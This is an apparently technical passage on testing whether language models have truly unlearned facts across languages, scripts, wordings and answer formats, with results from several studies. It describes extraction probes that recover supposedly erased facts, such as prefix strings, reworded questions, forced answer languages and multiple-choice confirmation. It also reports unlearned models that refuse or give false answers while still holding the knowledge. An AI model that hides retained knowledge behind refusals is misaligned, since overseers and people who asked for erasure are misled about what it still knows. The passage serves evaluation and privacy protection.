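A tester who has 40 sound Hindi questions still has to choose which scripts, wordings and answer languages to test. People write Hindi in Devanagari, its native script, or in Latin letters. They can phrase a request for the same fact in many ways, and they can ask in Hindi but want the reply in English. Two scripts, three wordings and three forms of answer (Devanagari, romanized Hindi and English) make 18 different probes for each fact. An unlearned model may fail most of them but answer a few correctly.

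Adding a script or wording takes more work than adding an answer language, because somebody has to write and check a new question text. A new answer language needs only an instruction such as "reply in English" and a translated answer key, so the 18 probes need six question texts. To find out which choice affects the result, the tester has to change one at a time.

### The language of the question and the language of the answer

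Skow and colleagues varied the two languages separately. Each model in this part of their work learned the facts in one language and then unlearned them in the same language. The table gives averages over three model families. The gain is the rise in answer likelihood over the base model, which never saw the facts, and removal is 1 − R as a percentage.

| | Question and answer in the training language | Only the question in another language | Both in another language |
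|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from teaching | +0.82 | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Removal by SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% |
| Removal by GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% |
| Removal by RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% |

Translating the question removes a little under half of the gain, and translating the answer as well removes nearly all of it. The models differ mainly when the answer is also translated. With only the question translated, all three families gained between 0.45 and 0.49. With both translated, Tiny Aya gained 0.14, Qwen 0.10 and Llama 0.03. Even in Danish, its best language with both translated, Tiny Aya gained only about 0.30.

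These gains limit what a test can detect. Under the minimums that Skow and colleagues set for R, all 173 other language–script pairs qualified when only the question changed. When both changed, 36 to 117 qualified, depending on the model. A test that uses only native routes would therefore give no usable result for at least 56 of the 173 pairs.

SimNPO and RMU removed a smaller share of the knowledge when the question and answer languages both changed than when only the question language did. GradDiff's 110.5 percent means that it pushed the average below the retain-only model's, but a model with such an average can still retain part of a fact in individual languages.

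RMU left 8.9 percent of the gap when only the question changed and 36.5 percent when the answer changed too, but these are shares of very different amounts. Multiplied by the gains, they come to about 0.04 and 0.03 in answer likelihood, so the leftovers are close to equal even though the native route's percentage is four times as high. This is a rough estimate, because the gains are measured from the base model instead of the retain-only model, and the removal figures may leave out languages where the original model knew little. A tester should publish the likelihoods next to R, because R measures only how evenly a method works across routes, and a person who wants their name removed also needs to know how probable the name still is.

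### Telling the model which language to answer in

Xiang and colleagues took a model that had learned facts about authors in one of five languages and questioned it in another. They compared its replies in the language of the question with its replies when told to use the language of learning, a method they call cross-lingual prompting. For Qwen2.5-7B, replies in the language of learning scored higher for all 20 pairs of languages, by 5 to 61 points out of 100 (20 on average). The model that had learned the facts in English scored only 11 on German questions when it replied in German, and 61 points more when it replied in English.

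Xiang and colleagues seem to have measured these gains before unlearning. If so, the gains show which routes give access to a fact before unlearning, not which ones still work afterward. But the gains correlated with how far unlearning spread (r = 0.50). The model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 on English questions when it replied in English, and 33 points higher when it replied in Turkish. Unlearning in English then lowered its score on Turkish questions by 55 points. The English questions evidently gave access to the facts, although the model could hardly state them in English.

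Shao and colleagues found that forgotten facts were harder to recover when they asked the question in one language (the language of unlearning, in their notation) and told the unlearned model to answer in another. The mean ROUGE-L score on the forget set, which measures overlap with the reference answer, fell from 0.0658 to 0.0237 in common-goal forgetting and from 0.0418 to 0.0198 in language-conditioned forgetting. They conclude that asking and answering in the same language is the stricter test.

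The difference between the two results can be explained by the languages in which the models learned the facts. The models of Xiang and colleagues learned to state each fact in only one language, and the instruction moves the answer into that language. Shao and colleagues taught their facts in all ten languages, always with question and answer in the same one. Every native route therefore used a combination that the model had seen in training, and the instruction switched it to one that it had not seen. The likelihood gains in the table above fit the same explanation, since most of the gain remains when the question is translated but the answer stays in the training language. In all three studies, the model gave the fact most readily in a language in which it had learned to give it.

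The native route is the stricter test for facts that a model learned in every tested language, but if the model learned a fact in only one language, the native route is probably the weaker test in almost all the others.

I would not treat the forced test as proof that switching is harmless, even for facts learned in ten languages, and a report on an unlearned model should not present it as proof.

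Scores on the retain set fell too, so part of the drop comes from the difficulty of the instruction. The forget scores were also very low to begin with, which left little for either route to recover. The retain-only model, which never saw the facts, scores 0.208 on ordinary questions about the same common-goal facts. Both 0.0658 and 0.0237 are below that. A few pairs, such as Arabic questions with Thai answers, still scored high.

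The question also stayed in the language where unlearning acts most directly. A more demanding version would put the question in a language that the unlearning never touched, dictate the answer language, and give the same instruction to the original and retain-only models so that R can be computed. (Models also switch languages without being told to, which is a matter for scoring.)

### Native script and Latin letters

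To isolate the effect of the question's script, Skow and colleagues kept all answers in native-script Hindi. They ran unlearning on some models with questions in Devanagari and on others with the same questions in Latin letters, then tested every model on both. One test question, in Hindi, was about Kalkidan Abera's genre. After unlearning with romanized questions, the likelihood of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when this question was romanized, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

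The full experiment has 16 runs, which combine two model families, two random seeds, two unlearning methods (SimNPO and RMU) and the two scripts. Each run measures the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which rises as the answer becomes less probable. It rose more when the test used the same script as the unlearning. The extra rise was 6.05 for SimNPO (95 percent interval 5.83 to 6.27) and 8.26 for RMU (7.66 to 8.80). An extra rise of 6.05 corresponds to a factor of about 420 in probability.

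The direction of this effect is hard to doubt, but its size is harder to interpret. Every run lasted 100 updates, whether or not the model had reached the level of the retain-only model. If that level is 0.05, a fall from 0.984 raises the negative log-likelihood by only 3.0, so a rise of 6 or more goes far past the point where the fact is gone. Part of the measured advantage is therefore excess suppression in the script used for unlearning, and it doesn't show how much knowledge survived on average in the other script. The intervals come from resampling the 20 authors behind the 318 test facts, so they don't cover differences between model families.

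Lizzo and Heck romanized the whole dataset, including the answers, for Hindi and Chinese. They used their own method, UNLEARN, which looks for the directions in the model's weights that encode the forget set and removes them. They measured forgetting with TOFU's forget quality, a p-value, and counted it as successful when the p-value exceeded 0.1.

| Model and language | Unlearned native, tested native | Unlearned romanized, tested native | Unlearned romanized, tested romanized | Unlearned native, tested romanized |
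|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Hindi | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.090 |
| Llama 4, Hindi | 0.188 | 0.085 or 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.173 |
| Aya-23, Hindi | 0.194 | 0.178 | 0.210 | 0.156 |
| Aya-23, Chinese | 0.124 | 0.116 | 0.184 | 0.085 |
| Magistral, Chinese | 0.181 | 0.127 | 0.219 | 0.092 |

The Llama 4 row has two values in one cell because the tables of Lizzo and Heck give different results. Elsewhere, the value is always higher when unlearning and testing use the same script, though sometimes by very little. Unlearning with romanized text passed the threshold when tested in native script in at least four of the five rows, while unlearning in native script passed it when tested in romanized text in only two. For the Kalkidan Abera probe, however, romanized unlearning barely changed the native-script answer.

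The unlearning method is one possible reason. SimNPO and RMU train the model on particular prompts, and Skow and colleagues paired romanized questions with Devanagari answers. This combination is unusual, so a model could learn to treat it as a signal to withhold the answer. UNLEARN edits the weights directly, and in Lizzo and Heck's English–Spanish tests it was the only method that reached their threshold across languages. The measures also differ. A p-value above 0.1 means that the test found no clear difference, not that the scores agree, and the difference between 0.116 and 0.124 is not meaningful. Running SimNPO on fully romanized data, and UNLEARN on romanized questions with native-script answers, would distinguish between these explanations.

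In the common case where the unlearning used English and the budget covers only one script, the same experiments suggest that native script is the more demanding choice. After English unlearning, forget quality in romanized Hindi was 0.174 for Llama 3 and 0.149 for Aya-23, but about 0.040 in Devanagari for both. For Llama 4, the romanized and Devanagari values were nearly equal, at 0.095 and 0.085. The romanized version also always had the higher value in Chinese. The reason may be that romanized text shares letters and word pieces with English.

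Text can be romanized in several ways. Skow and colleagues' romanized probe begins *Mujhē batāiē*, with the long vowels marked as in a library catalogue. People typing on a phone are more likely to write *mujhe bataiye*, which the model splits into different tokens. A test meant to reflect ordinary use needs the informal spelling. Romanization matters less for Chinese, because people who type in pinyin, the standard romanization, usually do so to produce characters and seldom send the pinyin itself.

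### The wording of the question

Skow and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reword TOFU's English questions using a linguistic catalogue of 25 paraphrase types. Because not every type suits every question, this produced 52,916 rewordings of 4,000 questions. After unlearning with SimNPO, they ranked the types by comparing two at a time on each question. The wording that made the correct answer more likely won.

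Changing a modal verb (such as "can" or "might") ranked first in all three model families and won 67.6 percent of comparisons. Rearranging main and subordinate clauses won 58.8 percent, and changing the sentence form, for example from a question to a command, won 58.1 percent. In one pair of probes about an author born in Baku, the correct answer was at 0.827 after unlearning for a request beginning "Tell me", but at 0.621 for a "What is" question with the date and place in reverse order.

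Before unlearning, modal-verb changes had won 77.7 percent, so unlearning reduced their lead. Synonym substitutions also lost ground, falling from about 52 or 53 percent to about 46 or 47. Types that rebuild the sentence, including changes to clause structure, sentence form, voice and word order, each gained roughly four to seven points. This suggests that unlearning carries over better to a question with a few words replaced than to one with a new structure. The evidence is thin, though, since the modal-verb type covers only 28 questions and some pairs of types share as few as 12.

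Some of these differences may also come from the question's wording rather than from memory. TOFU's answers are often full sentences that repeat parts of the question. If the question gives the place and date in the same order as the answer, those words become easier to predict, even for a model that doesn't know the name. Subtracting the retain-only model's scores would remove much of this effect, but the win rates don't include that correction.

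For CLLPU, Shao and colleagues used the rewordings only for testing. On the forget set, the average ROUGE-L score for the rewordings ranged from 3.7 points lower to 1.6 points higher than the score for the core questions, across methods and settings. In languages other than the source language, the rewordings usually scored lower. They conclude that rewording rarely recovers a forgotten fact.

The two studies measure different things. A win rate records which wording is better, however small the margin, and the ranking leaves out the original wording, so it can't show that any paraphrase recovers more than the question used for unlearning. ROUGE-L scores the text the model writes, which a small change in likelihood may not alter. Shao and colleagues' models also had little left to recover. In common-goal forgetting, all six unlearning methods brought the average forget score below the retain-only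 model's 0.208.

An average over rewordings can also hide facts that the model can still recall. Suppose a model answers 2 of 100 core questions correctly, and recalls 5 other facts under only one of their three rewordings each. The rewordings then score 5 out of 300, or 1.7 percent, which is lower than the 2 percent for the core questions, even though 7 facts are recoverable. A tester should therefore also count the facts that at least one wording recovers, and make the same count for the retain-only model, because more attempts produce more lucky guesses.

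The raw difference also doesn't account for the original model's scores. On the retain set, scores for core questions and rewordings differed by as much as 20.7 points in the source language, and Shao and colleagues warn that core questions alone can overstate what a model has kept. If the original model also did worse on rewordings of the forget set, equal scores after unlearning would not mean equal residual access. Suppose the original scores 0.85 on core questions and 0.70 on rewordings, the retain-only model scores 0.20 on both, and the unlearned model scores 0.30 on both. R is then 0.10/0.65 = 0.15 for the core questions and 0.10/0.50 = 0.20 for the rewordings.

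### A rule for choosing routes

The first test uses the original wording, in the source language and the script used for unlearning, to check whether the unlearning worked at all. The choice of other scripts, wordings and answer languages depends mainly on how the model learned the facts.

| How the model learned the fact | Test first | Then add |
|---|---|---|
| In one known language | Questions in each language that users are likely to write, answers in the language of learning | Native routes where the original model clearly knows the answer |
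| In several known languages | The native route in each of them | Questions in other user languages, answers in one of the languages of learning |
| In pretraining, from unknown languages | Native routes in English and in the main language of public sources about the subject | Questions in other user languages, answers in either of those two |

The last row is a reasoned guess, because all the experiments used facts taught by fine-tuning. The original model's scores can correct it. If that model scores much higher on a fact in Turkish than in English, Turkish belongs among the answer languages.

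The choice of scripts and wordings depends on who might ask. For ordinary users, the tester should include every script they write in, with informal spelling where that is normal, and at least one script that the unlearning didn't use. Two wordings are a sensible minimum: the one from the unlearning data and a direct request with a different sentence structure. Someone trying to extract the fact will also combine changes, such as asking a romanized question in a new wording and specifying the answer language. Testing one change at a time can miss facts that only a combination recovers. A tester who expects such attempts can use half of the facts to find the changes that recover the most, then combine those changes and report the result on the other half. This prevents changes that worked by chance on the first half from inflating the reported result.

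Suppose that the model learned and unlearned Elvin Mammadov's name in English, and that the likely users write Russian and Azerbaijani. The basic set has six routes:

- English question, English answer
- Russian question, English answer
- Azerbaijani question, English answer
- Russian question, Russian answer
- Azerbaijani question, Azerbaijani answer
- Russian question in Latin letters, English answer

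Adding a direct request to the first three makes nine probes per fact, built from seven question texts. Crossing all four forms of the question with two wordings and three answer languages would take 24 probes per fact. For 40 facts, the nine-probe design needs 360 probes instead of 960, and each probe goes to all three models.

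## Multiple choice, free answers and answer likelihood

The nine-probe plan specifies the language, script and wording of each question, but the tester still has to choose what kind of reply to ask for. In a free-answer test, the model has to write "Elvin Mammadov". In a multiple-choice test, it picks from four names. A likelihood test measures the probability that the model gives the correct name, without requiring it to write or pick one.

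A free answer demands the most of the model, which has to know the name, give it instead of refusing, and spell it in the answer language. Multiple choice only requires the model to prefer the correct name over three others, so it can expose knowledge that free answers hide. But the model also has to connect the name with an option letter, and unlearning can disrupt its use of the letters even if it still knows the name. Measuring the likelihood the model assigns to the name avoids both refusals and letters, and can detect traces of knowledge too weak for the model ever to write the name.

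### Format gaps without unlearning

Even a model that has unlearned nothing usually does better when given answer options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots on same-day BBC reports in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. It compared their replies to one day's questions with and without five answer options, which gave 850 pairs. Three language models graded the free answers. Without the options, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percent for the best chatbots and 16 to 17 percent on average, with the largest drops among the weaker chatbots.

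For the same reason, a model may lose more accuracy in its weaker languages when it has no answer options. In the main two-week test, which used only multiple choice, accuracy was 79 percent in Hindi and 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. If so, the gap between Hindi and the other languages would be wider with free answers, but this is only a guess. The format comparison has about 140 pairs per language, spread over six chatbots, so it could reveal only large differences between languages. The chatbots could also search the web, so their scores depend heavily on finding the right article.

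An unlearning test therefore has to include the original model's answers in both formats and every language. If the original model already does much worse on free Hindi answers than on Hindi multiple choice, a similar gap after unlearning doesn't mean that unlearning only suppressed the free answers and left the knowledge in place.

### Knowledge behind refusals and wrong answers

Some methods train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. Gu, Du and colleagues found in *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) that one such method produced many refusals in free answers while multiple-choice accuracy stayed high. They tested Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. A test with only free answers would have counted these refusals as forgetting.

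They also trained a model to refuse after RMU had lowered its multiple-choice accuracy. It refused 63.4 percent of the questions at first, but when they asked again, only 26.2 percent had been refused both times. An unstable refusal therefore does not prove hidden knowledge, since a model that stops refusing may make up an answer.

Other methods replace the true answer with false ones. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) compared one such method, WHP+, with their own method, DF-MCQ. WHP+ trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name put in, while DF-MCQ trains it to give all option letters equal probability on questions about the target. The facts came from Wikipedia articles about five pairs of people, and the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had learned them in its original training.

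| Measure | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answers: overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) | 53.0 | 21.0 | 10.7 |
| Free answers: refusals | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
| Five options: correct | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| True statements: "Yes" | 100% | 100% | 77.6% |
| False statements absent from WHP+ training: "Yes" | 47.7% | 100% | 65.5% |

After WHP+, the model placed the birth of Benedetto Varchi, an Italian, in New York when it answered freely. When given five options, it was right 36.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for blind guessing. Results differed widely between people. Accuracy fell from 100 to 18.2 percent for one pair of people but rose from 48.7 to 71.8 percent for another, so the multiple-choice test shows no forgetting for the second pair.

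The yes-no questions can mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting knowledge that a model may not have. The WHP+ model answered "Yes" to every statement about the targets, true or false, so we can't infer what it knows from its 100 percent score on the true ones. A yes-no test needs false statements too, and the useful figure is the difference between the "Yes" rates on true and false statements. For DF-MCQ that difference is about 12 points, which may reflect some remaining knowledge. It may also be chance, because there were only 23 true statements and the standard error of the "Yes" rate on those alone is about 9 points.

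### When unlearning disturbs the option letters

DF-MCQ's 18.9 percent accuracy on five-option questions is weak evidence that the facts are gone, because the method trains the model to give each answer letter the same probability. The high refusal rate in free answers is somewhat more independent evidence, although Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused.

A control in the same study shows damage that a free-answer test would miss. The researchers also asked about details in the same Wikipedia articles that were unrelated to the person, such as where the town of Rantzau is. After DF-MCQ, accuracy on these questions fell from 76.7 to 63.2 percent with five options, while the free-answer score rose slightly, from 59.6 to 60.5. Accuracy on yes-no questions also fell, from 45.0 to 37.3 percent, so disturbed option letters cannot fully explain the damage. The model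 could still give these facts in writing, but it had become worse at judging answers supplied in the question.

Multilingual tests are particularly at risk if unlearning disrupts a model's use of option letters, because questions in Russian or Hindi often keep the Latin letters A to D. If unlearning in English causes this problem in questions about Elvin Mammadov, the model may also fail the Russian questions about him, which would look like forgetting that has spread to Russian. A tester can check for this by labelling the options with numbers or Cyrillic letters, or by scoring the names instead of the labels.

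### Scoring the letter or the text

There are two common ways to read a choice from a model's probabilities. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, define them as follows:

- **Letter scoring** shows the model the question with its lettered options and takes the letter with the highest probability as the next token.
- **Text scoring** shows the model only the question and calculates (1/|a|) × log Pr(a | question) for each answer a, where |a| is its number of tokens. The answer with the highest value wins.

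In this version, the model doesn't see the list of options during text scoring. The two scores therefore differ both in what the model reads and in what the tester measures.

Feng and colleagues scored models by answer letter and by answer text to check whether unlearned knowledge returns after a little fine-tuning. Researchers often fine-tune on data from outside the forget set for this test, and if accuracy jumps, they conclude that the knowledge was still there. The fine-tuned models tended to recover their original accuracy on WMDP-Bio when scored by letter, but they didn't show a similar recovery when scored by text, particularly the models unlearned with NPO. Unlearning would thus count as a failure under the letter score and as largely successful under the text score.

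NPO's training may explain part of this, since it lowers the same kind of probability that text scoring measures. A model may still pick the right answer when it appears as a lettered option. In that case, a low text score would not show that the knowledge is gone.

A recovered letter score isn't conclusive either. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions about authors it had never encountered. They attribute the increase to accidental regularities throughout the dataset. The small model may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general. Either way, its letter score rose without any knowledge of those authors, so the retain-only model needs the same fine-tuning before the results can be compared.

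Feng and colleagues found a similar split when they searched for a string of text that would bring the answers back when placed before each question. With that string, the model chose the right letter for 53.9 percent of questions and gave a correct open-ended reply for 26.3 percent. Guessing among four letters would score 25 percent, but a free answer is rarely right by luck. If the model saw no options in the open-ended version, 26.3 percent could still be a substantial amount of knowledge.

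Even letter scoring has variants. In another experiment, the same researchers compared the original Zephyr-7B with versions unlearned by RMU and NPO, and measured the shortest added string that still produced the right answer. When the correct letter only had to beat the other three letters, unlearning reduced the success rate slightly. When it had to beat every token in the vocabulary, both methods reduced the rate a lot. The unlearned models evidently still tended to rank the right letter above the others, but often ranked some unrelated token highest. When the models had to write the answer text, RMU lowered the success rate on two of the three subjects, while NPO tended to raise it above that of the original. A ranking of the two methods would therefore depend on which test was used.

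### Adding an "I don't know" option

Testers sometimes add "I don't know" as a fifth option, hoping that a model without the fact will choose it. When Gu and colleagues added it as option E, models unlearned with NPO and other methods based on gradient ascent chose it very often. But the models kept choosing E after the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California", so choosing "I don't know" was not good evidence that they lacked the fact.

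When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, the effect disappeared. The NPO model then chose "I don't know" 19.2 percent of the time and the sentence about California 17.7 percent of the time. For SimNPO, the rates were 20.8 and 19.9 percent. Random choice among five options would give 20 percent. These models had learned to avoid the letters A to D, which left only E.

A low rate of "I don't know" answers is no more informative than a high one. Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, pushes a model's internal activations toward the state in which it refuses. The resulting model refused 60.9 percent of free-answer questions but chose "I don't know" in only 7.2 percent of the multiple-choice ones. The option is therefore a poor measure of forgetting. Tests for leftover knowledge should omit it, since it lets the model avoid choosing an answer. Tests that include it need shuffled positions and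 an irrelevant sentence as a control.

### The same facts in four formats

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) presents ORT, a benchmark that tests facts about 200 famous people in four formats: simple questions, sentences with a blank, multiple-choice questions, and questions that the model must answer one character at a time. The multiple-choice questions test the same knowledge as the sentences with a blank, and the character-by-character questions test the same knowledge as the simple questions. The score is the probability of the whole correct answer.

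The table shows how much unlearning changed that probability for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each cell, the first figure is for facts to be forgotten and the second is for facts to be retained. Rejection tuning trains the model to refuse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer a refusal to its former answer. ROCR, Ye and colleagues' own method, edits the weights so that the model treats one person as another.

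| Method | Simple question | Blank | Multiple choice | Character by character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −42% / −8% | −49% / −21% | −20% / −8% | −15% / −4% |
| NPO | −47% / −6% | −53% / −21% | −20% / −7% | −17% / −5% |
| Rejection tuning | −58% / −48% | −34% / −29% | −6% / −5% | −19% / −14% |
| DPO | −49% / −33% | −27% / −20% | −4% / −1% | −12% / −6% |
| ROCR | −71% / −3% | −60% / −8% | −25% / −3% | −29% / −2% |

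Rejection tuning mostly taught the model to refuse a certain kind of question. It seems the best of the four standard methods if the test uses only simple questions, but it lowered the probability of the retained answers almost as much as that of the answers to be forgotten, and it had almost no effect on either set in multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO train on plain text instead of questions, and their effect carried over to fill-in-the-blank questions. The effect was weaker when the answer was a letter or a string of single characters, because the training text had never contained the answer in those tokens.

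The effect on multiple-choice results is weak partly because guessing keeps them above zero. If the questions have four options, a model without the fact still gives the right letter a probability of about 25 percent. Gradient ascent lowered Llama's result from 71.5 to 57.2 percent, which is 20 percent of the distance to zero but 31 percent of the distance to 25. Even 31 percent is less than the 42 percent drop for simple questions.

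The character-by-character results for Mistral-7B are harder to use. NPO lowered the probability of the forgotten answers by 80 percent, but it also lowered the probability of the retained answers by 72 percent. The model had largely lost the ability to answer one character at a time, and a tester who didn't check the retained facts would have reported excellent forgetting.

General benchmarks can also miss damage when they use multiple choice. Rejection tuning and DPO hardly changed Llama's scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which use multiple choice, but its score on TriviaQA, which requires free answers, fell significantly. A check for general damage has to use the same answer format as the test for forgetting.

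ORT is entirely in English, but its character-by-character format changes the tokens in an answer, as a change of script does. Writing "Баку" instead of "Baku" requires tokens that English unlearning text doesn't contain. If a method mainly suppresses particular tokens, as Ye and colleagues suspect of gradient ascent and NPO, it may miss a Cyrillic answer for the same reason it misses a spelled-out one.

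None of ORT's prompts require the answer as JSON, a table or code, although software built on language models often requests such output. A prompt to fill in the field "full_name" in a record is more like a sentence with a blank than a question, so a model that refuses based on the form of a question may not refuse here. Adding one JSON prompt per fact takes little extra work. The field name should be in the language of the probe, and all three models need the same prompt, because a small model may fail to write valid JSON even when it knows the answer.

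### Different questions about one claim

A change of format can also reverse the correct answer, which makes results hard to interpret. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took claims from scientific papers in the public corpus used to train the OLMo models. They wrote two questions per claim in each of four formats and divided the questions into two forget sets. They then unlearned one set and tested both to find out whether the claim itself was gone.

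The table gives error rates for computer science claims after unlearning the first set with GradDiff. The fill-in-the-blank questions came with two choices, so they are closer to multiple choice than to free answers. The assertion–reason questions ask whether two statements are true and whether one explains the other.

| Format | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions about the claims | Blind guessing |
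|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 15.2% | 6.5% | 75% |
| True or false | 67.3% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Blank with two choices | 38.6% | 17.3% | 50% |
| Assertion–reason | 50.6% | 17.6% | not comparable |

Paul and colleagues conclude that true/false and assertion–reason questions show stronger forgetting, but I doubt this for the true/false questions. A model that had lost the claims would be wrong about half the time, and this one was wrong two thirds of the time. It must have been favoring the wrong answer, either because it still retained the claim or because it had learned to answer "False".

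The second explanation also fits the 0.0 percent. Paul and colleagues print an example in which the answer to one true/false question is "True" and the answer to its partner is "False". If the two forget sets usually separate such partners, a model that tends to answer "False" would make many errors on one set and none on the other. The model can't be answering "False" to every question, since it erred on only 17.8 percent of true/false questions about the cited papers it was meant to retain. Still, every true/false probe should have a partner with the opposite answer in the same set.

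The researchers also tested whether the order of the options matters. They arranged the options of ten four-option questions in all 24 possible orders, which gave 240 versions. The model answered 227 of them correctly before unlearning and 114 afterward. The errors occurred at all answer positions, so a preference for one letter is unlikely to explain the drop. But 114 correct versions could mean that the model lost five claims completely and kept five, or that it answers inconsistently on all ten. Counting the correct orders for each question would distinguish these cases. The ten questions also aren't typical, because the error rate for multiple choice in the full set was between 1 and 15 percent, depending on the method.

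In a small likelihood test with 50 open questions and one method, the average negative log-likelihood of the target answers rose from 1.39 to 2.59. If this is the usual average per token, the typical token probability fell from about 0.25 to 0.075. Without a model that never read the papers for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 0.075 reflects knowledge.

### How token counts distort the likelihood

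The answer likelihood used in R is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which corrects for answer length. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n). With this correction, an answer the model would almost never give can score higher than one it gives often.

Suppose the answer is a name that has two tokens in English, each with a probability of 0.5. The whole name has a probability of 0.25, and the average per token (the geometric mean) is 0.50. In another script, the same name has eight tokens. The model gives the first a probability of only 0.05, but once the tester has supplied it, the other seven are easy to predict and get 0.95 each. The whole name then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁷ = 0.035, and the average per token is 0.66. The model is about seven times less likely to write the name in the other script, even though the average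 likelihood per token is higher there.

Languages that use many tokens per word are therefore more exposed to this effect, which may have contributed to the high Hindi score of Farashah and colleagues' retain-only model. TOFU's full-sentence answers worsen the problem in every language, because the average includes words copied from the question as well as the one unknown name.

R removes part of the distortion by subtracting the retain-only model's score, which includes the same easy tokens. To illustrate the remaining distortion, suppose the three models differ only on the first token. The original model assigns it a probability of 0.90, the retain-only model 0.02 and the unlearned model 0.05. All three assign 0.95 to every later token.

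| Answer and score | Original | Retain-only | Unlearned | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, whole answer | 0.855 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.03 |
| Eight tokens, whole answer | 0.629 | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.03 |
| Two tokens, average per token | 0.925 | 0.138 | 0.218 | 0.10 |
| Eight tokens, average per token | 0.944 | 0.586 | 0.657 | 0.20 |

The models know exactly as much in both scripts, and with whole-answer probabilities R is the same. With the average per token, R is twice as high for the longer answer. The easy tokens do cancel, but the root remains. If f, o and u are the first-token probabilities of the original, retain-only and unlearned models, then

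R = (u^(1/n) − o^(1/n)) / (f^(1/n) − o^(1/n))

As n grows, this approaches (log u − log o) / (log f − log o), which is 0.24 here. Longer answers therefore bring R closer to a comparison of logarithms, which gives more weight to differences between small probabilities. A tester who finds a higher R in Hindi than in English should check the token counts before concluding that the model retained more knowledge in Hindi.

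R also does not correct for damage that affects only the unlearned model. If unlearning makes the model less fluent in the eight-token script and the probabilities of the later tokens drop from 0.95 to 0.80, its average falls from 0.657 to 0.566. R then falls from 0.20 to −0.06, although the model is just as likely as before to start the name correctly.

A fixed likelihood cut-off means different things for answers of different lengths. The minimum of 0.10 set by Skow and colleagues corresponds to a whole-answer probability of 1 in 100 for a two-token answer and 1 in 100 million for an eight-token answer. They also require a minimum gain, which helps, but a route can still qualify even if the original model never writes the answer.

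Publishing the whole-answer probability next to the average would reveal most of these problems. A tester can also score only the words that state the fact, such as a name without the sentence around it. It also helps to compare that name with three others of similar length in the same script, because damage to the model's fluency should then affect all four about equally.

### Extraction strength

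Skow and colleagues also report *extraction strength*, which depends on how much of the answer a tester has to supply before the model can complete it. In its usual form, the tester gives the model the question and the first k of the answer's n tokens, and the model continues by always choosing the most probable next token. The extraction strength is 1 − k/n, where k is the smallest number of tokens after which the model produces the rest of the answer exactly. It is 1 when the question alone is enough and 0 when the tester has to supply the whole answer.

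A model may give a wrong answer when asked for the author's full name, but still complete "Elvin Mammadov" once given "Elvin". An attacker then needs only the first name. A free-answer test would miss this, and the answer's likelihood would show it only indirectly. Small changes in probability affect extraction strength only if they change which token is most likely.

Extraction strength also depends on the number of tokens in the answer. In the example above, some other token would normally be more likely than a first token with a probability of 0.05, but the model generates the later tokens, at 0.95 each, without help. The tester therefore has to supply one token in either script, so the extraction strength is 1 − 1/2 = 0.50 for the two-token answer and 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 for the eight-token answer. The retain-only model gets the same scores here, so neither score reflects leftover knowledge.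 Extraction strength, like likelihood, needs to be compared with the retain-only model's result.

### Combining formats and reading disagreement

A test that can read the model's probabilities should include four measurements for each fact and language:

- a free answer, with some allowance for other spellings when scoring it
- a multiple-choice question in four orders, so that the right answer appears once in each position, scored by letter
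- the text score for the same four answers
- the likelihood of the correct answer, as an average per token and as a whole

Multiple choice and free answers still work if the tester only has access to written replies. The tester needs to use the same formats for all three models and for a sample of retained facts, because a model can get worse at answering in any one format without losing the facts.

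The formats will often give different results after unlearning. In the table, "high" means clearly above the retain-only model's score, a comparison that also accounts for most lucky guesses.

| Result for the unlearned model | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers fail, but the right letter wins in every order | The model recognizes the fact but refuses or gives another answer | Whether the original model has a similar gap |
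| Letters are at chance, but the text score is high | Unlearning disturbed the letters | Multiple choice on retained facts, and other labels |
| The right letter wins, but the text score is low | Unlearning suppressed the words of the answer | The text score with the options displayed |
| Only the average likelihood is high | A weak trace, or a long answer with easy later tokens | The whole-answer probability |
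| Every format fails, on retained facts too | General damage | Nothing more can be said about forgetting |

A high score in one format deserves more weight than a low score in another. A model can fail for many reasons other than forgetting, but it is unlikely to beat the retain-only model in every order of the options without some knowledge of the fact. This holds only for formats chosen in advance, because a tester who tries a dozen formats and reports the highest score will eventually appear to find residual knowledge in a model that has none.

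If a person has asked for their data to be erased, I would count a fact as still accessible when the model reliably picks it in multiple choice, even if the model never writes it in a free answer. Someone who suspects that the author is called Elvin Mammadov can confirm it by putting the name in a list and asking the model to choose.

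## Matching answers across scripts, spellings and languages

A correct answer may not match "Elvin Mammadov" letter for letter. A model may write "Эльвин Мамедов" (the Russian spelling), "Elvin Mamedov" (the Russian spelling put back into Latin letters) or "Elvin Məmmədov" (the Azerbaijani original).

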